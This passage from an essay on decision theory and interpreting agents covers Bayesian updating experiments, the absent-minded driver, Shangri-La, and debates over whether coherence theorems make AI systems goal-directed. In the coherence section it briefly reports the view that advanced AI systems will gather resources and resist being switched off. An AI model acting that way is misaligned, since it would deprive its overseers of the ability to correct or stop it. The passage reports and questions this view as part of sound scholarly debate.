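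The same formula gives about 0.69 for a single card from a 70 per cent deck, close to the correct 0.70. Edwards's students were much more conservative over long series of chips. This suggests that combining many draws is a large part of the difficulty, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way a card points but have only a rough impression of how strongly. Someone who knows that her impression is rough should shift it towards the strength she would normally expect. On average, she will then overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. The pattern was indeed stronger in people who said they were less certain of their answers.

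On one version of this account, people conditionalise on their rough impressions. But they also knew how many cards of each suit were in the decks, and the strength of the evidence follows from that. They would not have needed an impression if they had been logically omniscient, meaning certain of everything that followed from what they knew. So this version assumes conditionalisation but not logical omniscience, which we also don't assume of people who can't factor 82,717 in ten seconds. Augenblick and colleagues also show that various rules other than conditionalisation would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that people conditionalise.

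### Evidence that only she noticed

The experimenters knew which chips or cards people had seen, but an interpreter usually knows much less about someone's evidence. Suppose a woman's credence that her train is cancelled rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while she waits on the platform, and we don't know why. Could we show that she had not conditionalised?

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that we usually could not. We can add a proposition E to the things she has credences about, and suppose she gave E a probability of 0.9 if the train was cancelled and 0.1 if it wasn't. Learning E then raised her credence in a cancellation from 0.5 to 0.9, just as seeing the litmus paper turn red raised her credence in acid. E could be anything nine times as likely if the train was cancelled as if it wasn't, such as a sigh from someone looking at a phone.

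The method also works when she has credences in many possibilities. For each one, we make the probability of E proportional to her new credence divided by her old one. The method fails only if these ratios have no upper limit, or if she comes to believe something she had given a credence of 0.

We can excuse a conservative answer about the chips in the same way. Someone whose credence in the mostly red bag rises from 0.5 to only 0.6 after a red chip has multiplied her odds by 1.5 instead of 7/3. Perhaps she also saw the experimenter frown and thought a frown was 14/9 times as likely with the other bag, which would account for the difference exactly. An interpreter might accept one such frown, but if evidence the interpreter hadn't seen weakened the effect of every chip, she ought to learn to expect it.

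### Testing a series of changes

Someone who conditionalises cannot expect her credence to rise or fall on average. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (working paper 2019, final version 2021), Augenblick and Rabin used this fact to devise a test of Bayesian updating that does not require the observer to know what evidence anyone received.

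They measure the *movement* of a credence by squaring each change, and its *uncertainty* by p(1 − p), which is greatest at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For someone who conditionalises, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose her credence is 0.5 and is equally likely to go to 0.8 or 0.2. Either way, the movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

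To see why this holds in general, let p be the old credence and q the new one. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

If the average value of q is p, the right-hand side averages zero. It is also zero for every q when p is 0.5, so the example illustrates the equality but can't be used to detect a violation. The test needs changes that start from a credence other than 0.5.

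Suppose, then, that eight out of ten bags are mostly red, so that everyone starts with a credence of 0.8, and that the commoner colour makes up 80 per cent of the chips in each bag. The experimenter draws one chip, which will be red 68 per cent of the time. A conditionaliser multiplies or divides her odds by 4. A conservative person might use 2 instead, and an excitable person 16:

| | Credence after red | Credence after blue | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
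|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionaliser | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Conservative | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Excitable | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.138 | 0.098 |

The conservative person's beliefs move too little for the certainty she gains, and the excitable person's move too much. An observer who recorded many such changes in belief could detect either error without seeing the chips. A person who overlooks half the chips can still pass this test, because she conditionalises on the ones she notices, while the beliefs of someone who forgets earlier chips tend to move too much.

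However, the averages in the table depend on how often red chips really appear. Suppose the conservative person believes that the more common colour makes up only two-thirds of each bag. She then expects a red chip 60 per cent of the time, and by her own calculation both averages are 0.012. She conditionalises perfectly but still fails the test, because she is mistaken about the bags. So someone who fails the test either did not conditionalise or had expectations that did not match the actual frequencies. Over a long series, experience should correct those expectations, unless the person started out too certain of them to learn.

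The test is also better at detecting too much movement than too little. If a Bayesian starts at 0.5 on a question that is eventually settled, her expected total movement is 0.25, so the chance of a total of 5 or more is at most 5 per cent. Eight swings between 0.1 and 0.9 would exceed 5. But no single series of credences can show that a person moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. If he never makes one, an observer's credence in his victory can rise from 0.5 to 1 in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing, and this can happen half the time. An interpreter therefore needs many series to identify a conservative person by this method.

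### Forecasters and markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to almost 600,000 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The estimates moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified, so as a group the forecasters changed their minds too much. Those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Careless reporting could explain the excess only if the random errors were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 for credences near 0.5. The organisers paid the forecasters for taking part and not for accuracy, so we can't be sure how carefully they thought about each estimate.

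The test needs only a record of probabilities, so researchers can apply it to a computer program, including a language model, as easily as to a person. One program's estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning moved about 7 per cent too little. The program based its estimates on past games that had reached a similar position, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may have gone wrong by ignoring how a game got there. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5 per cent too much, or about 1 per cent once the researchers removed very small trades.

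An average close to the correct figure can hide errors in both directions. Augenblick and colleagues separated early from late changes in the prices of more than five million sports bets and, over about twenty years, of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices moved too much long before the outcome, when most news is weak evidence about it, and too little towards the end, when news is strong evidence. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter of a game and underreacted to one in the fourth. Prices are only indirect evidence of beliefs, since they also depend on attitudes to risk, but here they show the same pattern as the cards.

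This helps reconcile the findings about forecasters with those about Edwards's students. A chip from a 70–30 bag is strong evidence by everyday standards, whereas most political news is weak evidence about an event months away. The chip experiments alone don't show that people are generally reluctant to change their minds.

### Why people ought to conditionalise

None of this counts against conditionalisation as a norm. The oldest argument for the norm is about betting. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Return to the two 70–30 bags, and suppose a woman plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in the mostly red bag if the first chip is red. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her three transactions, each of which she considers fair at the time:

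- Before the draw, she agrees to pay £70 for a ticket worth £100 if the bag is mostly red. The deal is off if the chip is blue.
- Also before the draw, she bets £5 at even odds that the chip will be red.
- If it is red, she sells the ticket back for £60.

If the chip is red, she loses £10 on the ticket and wins £5 on the bet. If it is blue, she loses the £5 bet. She is £5 worse off either way. Someone who planned to conditionalise would sell the ticket for £70, and the bookmaker could not exploit her like this.

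The argument applies only to people who have a plan that a bookmaker could know in advance. Some philosophers also object that a bookmaker could exploit a married couple with different credences in much the same way, though neither spouse need be irrational. They doubt that a person must agree with her earlier self any more than with her spouse.

The other main argument concerns accuracy and does not mention money. Suppose we penalise a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the bag is mostly red and 0 if it isn't. Before the draw, the woman has a credence of 0.35 that the bag is mostly red and the chip will be red, and 0.15 that the bag is mostly blue and the chip will be red. The part of her expected penalty that comes from red chips depends on the credence she plans to adopt:

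- with 0.7, it is 0.35 × 0.3² + 0.15 × 0.7² = 0.105;
- with 0.6, it is 0.35 × 0.4² + 0.15 × 0.6² = 0.110.

No plan does better than 0.7. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalising minimises expected inaccuracy for a wide class of penalties. But if the penalty were simply the distance from the truth, the best plan would be to become certain after one red chip, for the same reason that the linear payment scheme rewards exaggeration. The argument therefore depends on a view about what makes a credence accurate.

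Both arguments are about someone who has credences and does not conditionalise. If the norm of conditionalising were turned into a definition, nobody could break it, and the same is true of maximising expected utility. So the arguments give people with credences a reason to conditionalise, but no reason to deny that people who don't conditionalise have credences.

A weaker connection between evidence and belief might still be part of having credences. Edwards's students gave too little weight to the chips, but their answers depended on the evidence in an orderly way, which is why we can say how confident they were. If each red chip made a student *less* confident that the bag was the mostly red one, we would first suspect that he had confused the two bags. If his answers were unrelated to the chips, or to anything else he had seen or been told, we would have little reason to treat them as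 reports of his beliefs about the bags.

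## The absent-minded driver: doing best without remembering

Someone who always conditionalises never forgets anything she has learned, but people forget things, and machines have limited memories. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published an example about a man who makes the best possible plan that allows for his own forgetfulness, but seems to have a reason to abandon it as soon as he starts to carry it out.

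### Two exits that look the same

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar late at night who is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He can't leave himself a note.

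He can't plan to do one thing at the first exit and another at the second. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. But he can leave the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each exit gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives him 4/3.

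An expected-utility maximiser normally can't do better by randomising than by choosing the best option, because the value of a mixture is only an average of the options' values. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result of Isbell's, that randomising can do better only if someone may face the same choice more than once without being able to tell. This driver would be following one plan throughout, though an interpreter who saw him exit on some nights and continue on others might think he kept changing his mind.

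### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose first that he has no coin and plans never to exit. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he will pass both on this plan, so he is equally likely to be at either. If he exits now, he has an even chance of getting home, and his expected payoff is 2. If he sticks to the plan, he gets 1. So he should exit, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. But if he reasons like this, he would have left at the first exit, so he must be at the first exit now and should continue.

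A random plan does not solve the problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, then over many nights he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit his credence that it is the first should be 0.6. Suppose he now considers continuing with some other probability q from here on. This is worth 4q − 3q² if he is at the first exit and 4 − 3q if he is at the second. His expected payoff is

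0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q),

which is greatest when q is 1/3. It is then 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan.

If he expected himself to revise the plan in this way, his credence of 0.6 would change too. There is only one plan that he would never want to revise at an exit, which is to exit with probability 5/9, and it does worse than the plan he made in the bar:

| Chance of exiting | Why he might choose it | Average payoff |
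|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is the best plan without a random device | 1 |
| 1/3 | It is the best plan with one | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | He has only a coin | 1.25 |
| 5/9 | He would never want to revise it at an exit | 1.19 |

### What he can decide at an exit

The driver's calculation at the exit relies on a questionable combination of assumptions. He assumes that if he changes his plan now, he will also follow the new plan at the next exit. But he does not take the change as a sign that he followed the new plan at the previous exit, where he was in exactly the same position.

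One solution is to suppose that he decides only what to do at this exit. If he expects to follow the original plan at any other exit, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and he has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, defend this analysis and conclude that there was never a paradox. Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches the same plan by treating the driver as two agents, either of whom might have to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that one agent could always exit while the other always continues, which the driver can't do. The agents would then get home half the time, for an average of 2.

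The other solution is to suppose that he makes the same decision at both exits. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) pair each approach with a different way of forming beliefs. A driver who decides only about the present exit uses the long-run frequencies, as above. A driver who decides for both exits divides the probability of each whole journey equally among the exits on it. His expected payoff at an exit is then 4p − 3p² again, as it was in the bar. Both pairings therefore support exiting with probability 1/3.

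An example of Piccione and Rubinstein's shows why the pairing matters. A fair coin determines whether a road has one exit or two, and the driver passes every exit. If he divides the probability of each journey equally among its exits, then at any exit his credence that he is on the one-exit road is 1/2. He will therefore accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-exit road and loses $1 on the other. But on the two-exit road he accepts the bet twice and loses $2, so on average he loses 45 cents. He can avoid this loss if he realises that accepting now means accepting at every exit.

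Piccione and Rubinstein were still not convinced that there was one correct analysis. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes his mind now should not treat that as evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. In the original paper, they had suggested that expected-utility maximisation might not apply at the exit. Savage's theory requires the states of the world to be independent of what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first. Even so, they thought the driver should follow the plan he made at the bar.

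An interpreter may be unable to tell which reasoning a driver uses. Suppose he exits five times out of nine. He may prefer the motel to the disastrous area and have chosen the one plan he would never want to revise. Or he may be following the best advance plan, but value the motel at −0.5, slightly less than the disastrous area. We could distinguish these cases by offering him a direct choice between the area and the motel.

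### Bayes' rule with an extra condition

The driver can't follow the best plan of all, which is to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. If a system has no such limits and performs some task as well as possible, must it update its beliefs by Bayes' rule?

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) interpret a system from its policy, which is a full account of what it would do after every possible sequence of inputs. They attribute to the system a goal and a set of beliefs about its environment. The attribution is permissible when no other policy would be more likely to reach the goal at least once if those beliefs were true. The system need not be able to tell whether it has reached the goal.

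McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is the best possible for some attributed beliefs, then after any sequence of inputs and actions, the rest of the policy is the best possible for the updated beliefs. We update the beliefs by conditioning on everything the system has sensed and done, and on its not having reached the goal yet. They call this value-laden filtering, because the system's goal affects how its attributed beliefs change.

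The extra condition is surprising, since the system may well have succeeded already. In their example, a system succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell the two apart. In X it must take action A to succeed again, and in Y it must take action B to succeed at all. The best policy is to take action B, although the system is nine times as likely to be in X.

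A stranded climber whose radio can transmit but not receive might be in this position. One of two channels works, and her credence that it is channel 1 is 0.9. She has already called for help once on channel 1. Her overall chance of getting a message through stays at 0.9 if she uses channel 1 again, but rises to 1 if she switches to channel 2. She should therefore switch, even though channel 2 is probably dead, because the second call matters only if the first one failed.

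The proof generalises this reasoning. Suppose that, after some sequence of events, another way of continuing would give the system a better chance of reaching the goal, assuming it had not done so already. Then following the original policy up to that point and switching would have improved its chances from the start, so the original policy was not the best possible.

An interpreter can therefore describe the climber as certain, after her first call, that it failed. This description correctly predicts her second call, but seems wrong about what she believes. If someone offered her a bet on whether the first call got through, she would presumably think it probably had. McGregor and colleagues show that an interpreter can always instead attribute a goal that can be reached only once and beliefs that change by ordinary conditionalisation. On this attribution, the climber keeps her credence of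 0.9 in channel 1, but ignores it because a second message would add nothing.

Both attributions fit her policy equally well, and in each the interpreter supplied the updating rule. So when a system performs perfectly, we can't infer how it works inside from the fact that we can describe it as Bayesian. The result also shows that "the system updates by Bayes' rule" is incomplete until we specify the system's goals.

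### Where the update fails

Real systems rarely achieve the best possible performance, but they may do as well as their limits allow. McGregor and colleagues also consider policies that are best within a restricted class, such as those that use limited memory. The theorem does not hold for some of these classes.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) illustrates this with a simplified version of the problem. A driver is on a motorway with endless identical exits and succeeds only if he leaves at the second. He has no memory, so he must exit with the same probability each time. If he continues with probability p, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p). His best policy is to exit with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds one time in four.

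Suppose we interpret the driver as believing that he is starting this journey and wanting to leave at the second exit. After he continues past the first exit, we update the interpretation, and he should now believe that the next exit is the right one. But he still has only a 0.5 chance of exiting, and a driver with a 0.9 chance would do better from here, so the updated beliefs no longer fit what he does.

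The overview paper states that no attribution to this driver updates by value-laden filtering. This is too strong, because we could attribute to him the belief that nothing he does affects his chances. Every policy is optimal for someone who believes that, and remains optimal after any update, though this wouldn't explain why he exits half the time. The companion paper correctly makes a narrower claim, that the attribution fails to update if we attribute to him the problem he actually faces.

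A system that never randomises can have the same difficulty. A robot with two memory states, each of which produces one action, might have to begin with a special move and afterwards copy whichever of two signals it received last. It needs three actions but has states for only two, so it has to copy one of the signals badly. After the opening move, it would do better to use both states for copying, but its policy does not change. McGregor and colleagues construct an example of this kind for every finite number of memory states.

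McGregor and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the theorem to hold. For any two policies in the class and any history that both could produce, the class must also contain the policy that follows the first until that history has occurred and then switches to the second. They call such a class "closed under trajectory splicing". The class of all policies meets the condition, and so does the class of policies that never randomise. So does a class in which every action always has some minimum probability, which can describe a system that sometimes acts by mistake. The driver's class doesn't, because to switch after the first exit he would have to remember passing it.

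The condition is not necessary for the theorem. The class of policies that toss a coin at most once violates it, since splicing two of them can produce a policy that tosses twice. McGregor and colleagues assert, without a formal proof, that the theorem still holds for this class, because some policy without randomness is always at least as good.

We can still describe the driver in terms of beliefs if we don't update them between exits. At every exit, Piccione and Rubinstein's driver has a credence of 0.6 that it is the first, and given that credence, his plan is as good as any other choice there. This credence fits his evidence at the time, but he wouldn't get it by conditionalising on having passed an exit.

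### Two roads to Shangri-La

At the first exit the driver has not yet forgotten anything. He is uncertain where he is only because he would be in the same state at the second. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a purer case of this kind in 2003. You travel to Shangri-La through the mountains if a fair coin lands heads, and by sea if it lands tails. Travellers who go by sea have their memories replaced on arrival with memories of the mountains, while those who go through the mountains keep their real memories.

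Suppose you go through the mountains. On the way you can see them, so your credence in heads is 1. When you arrive, you remember the mountains, but you would have the same memories if you had come by the sea, so it seems your credence in heads should fall to 1/2. Conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1, so this change violates it, although nobody has interfered with your memory and you don't seem to have reasoned badly.

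It is hard to call this irrational, because you have no better policy. You would be in the same state after either journey, so any policy must give you the same credence in heads in both cases. If we penalise credences by the square of their distance from the truth, as in the accuracy argument for conditionalising, then the expected penalty, calculated before the toss, is 0.5 for a credence of 1 on arrival and 0.25 for a credence of 1/2. Remaining certain only when you came through the mountains would be better still, but you can't do that, just as the driver can't leave only at the second exit.

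The betting argument for conditionalising is no more troubling here. To profit from your loss of confidence, a bookmaker would have to make you an offer on arrival that he wouldn't make to travellers from the sea. If you knew he did this, you could infer from the offer which way you had come. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, argues more generally that only some betting arguments of this type reveal incoherence.

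Ordinary forgetting, which we earlier counted as a violation, is easier to reconcile with the rule. The rule tells you what to believe when the only change in your information is that you learn something. A woman who has forgotten Monday's dinner has lost information, so the rule, read literally, does not apply to her. We could treat Shangri-La similarly by saying that you had visual evidence on the road and have only an apparent memory on arrival. This reply saves the rule but leaves us with no advice for people whose memories fail.

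### A rule for each moment

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, would replace conditionalisation with a rule about what your present evidence supports. Under this rule, your past beliefs and experiences affect what you ought to believe now only through their effects on your present state of mind, such as your memories. In Shangri-La, your present evidence is that you seem to remember mountains. You were certain to have this evidence whichever way the coin landed, so your credence in heads should be 1/2. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a blog post about Arntzenius's cases, denies that these cases require any change of belief other than by conditionalising on evidence. The two views are compatible if you start from the credences you should have without any evidence and conditionalise them on all the evidence you have now.

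Hedden's own argument starts from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Conditionalisation tells each copy to build on the original's credences only if it is the same person, but Hedden thinks we can work out what each copy should believe from its evidence without settling that question. A defender of conditionalisation could appeal to psychological continuity instead of identity. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees and that it is unclear why continuity should affect what the evidence supports.

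Hedden has to explain what is wrong with Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new, if only the present matters. Hedden answers that Frank's evidence stays the same and so requires the same beliefs all day, which means Frank must be unreasonable at least some of the time. This works only if the evidence never allows more than one rational opinion. If it allows several, as it seemed to for the bold man and the cautious man in the quarry, Frank could be reasonable at every moment and still be fickle.

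Frank's fickleness is a practical problem for an interpreter, who cannot use what he thinks at breakfast to predict what he will say at lunch. Most people's opinions are more stable than his, and Hedden can explain this because people usually remember their evidence. An interpreter can therefore carry yesterday's credences forward by default, and check what the person remembers when a prediction fails. Suppose the woman with the umbrella heard a forecast at breakfast that raised her credence in rain to 0.8, but leaves her umbrella at home at noon. If she has forgotten the forecast and her credence is back at 0.4, leaving the umbrella is the best choice given what she now believes and her usual dislike of getting wet.

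## Thermostats and twitching robots: when any behaviour maximises something

If a woman leaves her umbrella at home when rain is forecast, an interpreter can explain her choice by supposing that she forgot the forecast. With enough freedom to attribute beliefs and desires, an interpreter can make any behaviour look like the best choice, even that of a machine that has neither. This is a problem for anyone who defines an agent as something that maximises expected utility. It is also central to a long argument about whether we can predict how advanced AI systems will behave by assuming that they maximise expected utility.

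### A utility function for twitching

A robot that lies on the floor and twitches because a fixed program drives its motors can be described as maximising expected utility. We can define a history as a complete record of everything the robot senses and does, then assign utility 1 to every history in which it does exactly what its program makes it do and 0 to every other history. Twitching as programmed guarantees the maximum utility, so the robot maximises expected utility whatever credences we give it, and the same method works for a rock.

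We have to assign utilities to whole histories. Suppose we instead gave the robot one point for each correct twitch over ten seconds, and the third twitch would break its battery. It would score 3 by making that twitch and 9 by skipping it, so its actual behaviour would not be the best available. With the all-or-nothing version, it would score zero if it skipped even one twitch.

If random numbers drive the motors, the robot may act differently each time it is in the same situation. But we can say that it is indifferent between all histories, in which case whatever it does is as good as anything else.

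Neither utility function helps us predict the robot. We can't write down the first until we know every twitch, and the second is compatible with any behaviour.

### What every system has and only predictable ones have

McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that every policy is among the best possible for some attribution of goals and beliefs, because we can always suppose, as we could with the absent-minded driver, that the system believes that nothing it does affects its chances.

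That attribution fits every other policy equally well, so it doesn't distinguish the system from anything else. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask when a policy is the *only* best one for some attribution. They show that this is possible exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

To see why a deterministic policy always qualifies, suppose the robot believes it has an even chance of success at each step until it departs from its program, and no chance from then on. If it follows the program for ever, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it departs at the fourth step, it has had only three chances, so its probability of success is 7/8. Any departure lowers its probability of success, provided that it thinks every possible signal might arrive, so that its response to each one matters.

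A random policy never qualifies, because one of the options it mixes must do at least as well as the mixture. (As McGregor and colleagues point out, this need not hold when a system's abilities are limited, as the absent-minded driver's are.)

McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a kind of "no-go theorem". Every deterministic system behaves in the only way that would be best for something with certain goals and beliefs, so we can't identify agents just by watching what they do. Those goals and beliefs are also far from unique. Savage's theorem leaves open only the zero and unit of a person's utilities, whereas the attributions that fit a thermostat can have almost nothing in common. We could attribute to it a desire to keep the room at 20 degrees, or a belief that disaster will follow unless it clicks on and off in exactly this pattern.

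### Too few agents or too many

Defining an agent as an expected-utility maximiser excluded most people when utilities were assigned to things like petrol and groceries. Utilities can now be assigned to whole histories, so any behaviour maximises some utility function, and even a rock counts as an agent under this definition.

A definitional theorist might compromise by allowing only utilities for results, such as the temperature of a room, and ruling out complete indifference. That would count the thermostat as an agent and probably exclude the twitching robot. But she would have to decide what counts as a result, for example whether lying in a particular position on the floor does. Lewis's principles of humanity and Broome's limit on distinguishing outcomes are attempts to answer such questions. Both depend on a view about what it makes sense to want, which the formula for expected utility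 doesn't supply.

She could also insist that an agent must have preferences, not merely behave as if it had them. Savage's theorem does start from preferences. Under this definition, a rock is not an agent because it prefers nothing. That seems right, but it means that agents differ from rocks in having preferences, and the rule about maximising only distinguishes some agents from others.

The problem is less serious for the interpretive reading. An interpreter assumes that a woman is more or less maximising something, rather than using the rule to find out whether she is. He also assumes that she wants roughly what people usually want, and predicts that she will take her umbrella. The prediction can be wrong because he has limited the desires he will attribute to her.

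### Does the threat of sure loss make agents maximise?

Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. A trader can make all three swaps with her, leaving her with the apple she started with and three pennies poorer. Economists call this a money pump. Coherence arguments extend this case to a general claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. A highly capable agent would notice and stop, so we should expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility. Some AI researchers infer that such systems will pursue goals single-mindedly, gather resources and resist attempts to switch them off.

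Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this inference uses two different ideas of maximising. The argument shows at most that a capable system will maximise *some* utility function, and the twitching robot already does that. Even the woman with the fruit might want that exact sequence of trades. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates Shah's point with someone who pays to fly to Paris and back. She has spent money to end up where she started, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

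Shah allows that advanced AI systems may pursue goals, since people may well build them to, but argues that we can't infer this from the theorems alone.

### An egg and a wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects instead that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem sets four conditions on preferences and does not involve losses. Betting arguments like the one for conditionalisation do involve losses, but they restrict only a person's credences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding inferior policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent can rank everything.

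Thornley focuses on that assumption, called completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she might well still prefer neither. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utilities can represent it, because if two options have equal utility, any improvement to one gives it the higher utility.

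A money pump can exploit people with gaps in their preferences. The woman swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, which she doesn't think is worse. She then swaps the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't think is worse than the album. She has lost a dollar, but nothing forced her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, the policy protects her from every pump of this kind, and she never has to choose against her preferences.

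Shah's claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function is compatible with Thornley's claim that this woman can't be an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley is discussing her preferences between eggs and albums, while Shah is discussing what she does over a whole history. We can always write a utility function for histories on which she is right to keep the album after giving up the dollar. That function will fit her choices but won't represent the gap in her preferences.

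A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely, proves that it is false in general and considers variations on it. So whether sure losses push agents towards maximising depends on further assumptions about what they want and which offers they will face.

### Boards that vote in circles

The philosopher Adam Bales questions whether capable systems would bother to make themselves immune to money pumps. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, their board will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In principle a trader could pump money out of the company, yet companies with boards like this survive in very competitive markets.

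Bales gives several reasons why this might be so. A money pump does no harm unless somebody knows about the circular preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers. Anyone able to do all that could probably cheat the company in another way, such as by lying to it, and consistent preferences don't protect against lies. Checking a large number of preferences for consistency also takes a lot of computation that the company could use for something else.

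He also points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Someone who violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. This may be unwise, but each penny lowers her risk of disaster, so she has not suffered a sure loss.

Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation might push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, especially where they are likely to meet an exploiter. This conclusion is much weaker than that of the original argument, but it is probably enough for an interpreter who treats maximisation as a default assumption.

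### Two couples in parked cars

Grace accepts that any behaviour *could* be coherent, but thinks this matters less than Shah's readers have supposed. An argument can give us reason to expect some kinds of behaviour more than others without ruling any out. Whether a system is coherent also depends on what it actually wants, which an observer can't settle by inventing desires that would fit the behaviour.

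Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and finally a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first got for $5. If it wanted that exact series of purchases, it has no reason to change. But if one mechanism inside it favours saving money, another favours better memberships, and it weighs them differently each time, then both the program and its owner have a reason to change how it makes decisions. If either acts on that reason, the program's behaviour will change too.

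This reply requires preferences that are more than a summary of behaviour. Grace defends such preferences by comparing two couples in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, the parts of a single mind or machine might be in conflict even when its behaviour doesn't show it yet.

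Grace thinks resolving such conflicts usually makes a system more goal-directed, since it stops working against itself. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to resolve them is, and notes that people still give inconsistent answers to Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of human existence. Her argument doesn't apply directly to a system that has nothing like preferences, such as the twitching robot.

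Another reply appeals to how people train AI systems. Training by reward usually scores results, such as points in a game or finished tasks. A system that wasted resources going round in circles would score badly, so training would tend to remove that behaviour, even if some strange utility function fitted it. I find this the most convincing reason to expect capable machines to have recognisable goals, but it rests on facts about training. The theorems then help to describe how something with those goals would choose.

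### When talk of goals helps us predict

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, agrees with Shah that every object perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. He adds that this doesn't make it a good idea to model every object as a maximiser. If modelling an object this way is useful, its behaviour will probably seem goal-directed to you.

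This is close to Dennett's test, on which something has beliefs if we can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent. He thought how much this helps depends partly on the alternatives, such as predicting it from the laws of physics or from its design. Martians who could calculate our movements from physics would not need to think of us as believers, but he thought they would miss a real pattern in what we do.

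Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply the test to three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone more simply than saying it wants to reach the ground, because that goal leaves us to explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, would be mostly an enormous list of numbers, so it is much shorter to say that the network wants to win.

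*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) presents a thought experiment about why such descriptions work at all. In it, a scientist understands physics but has no notion of a mind. She studies a small blob on a floor below two chutes 10 cm apart. A ball rolls down a complicated slope and takes up to five seconds to drop out of one of them. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob is under the correct chute within five seconds of the ball's release.

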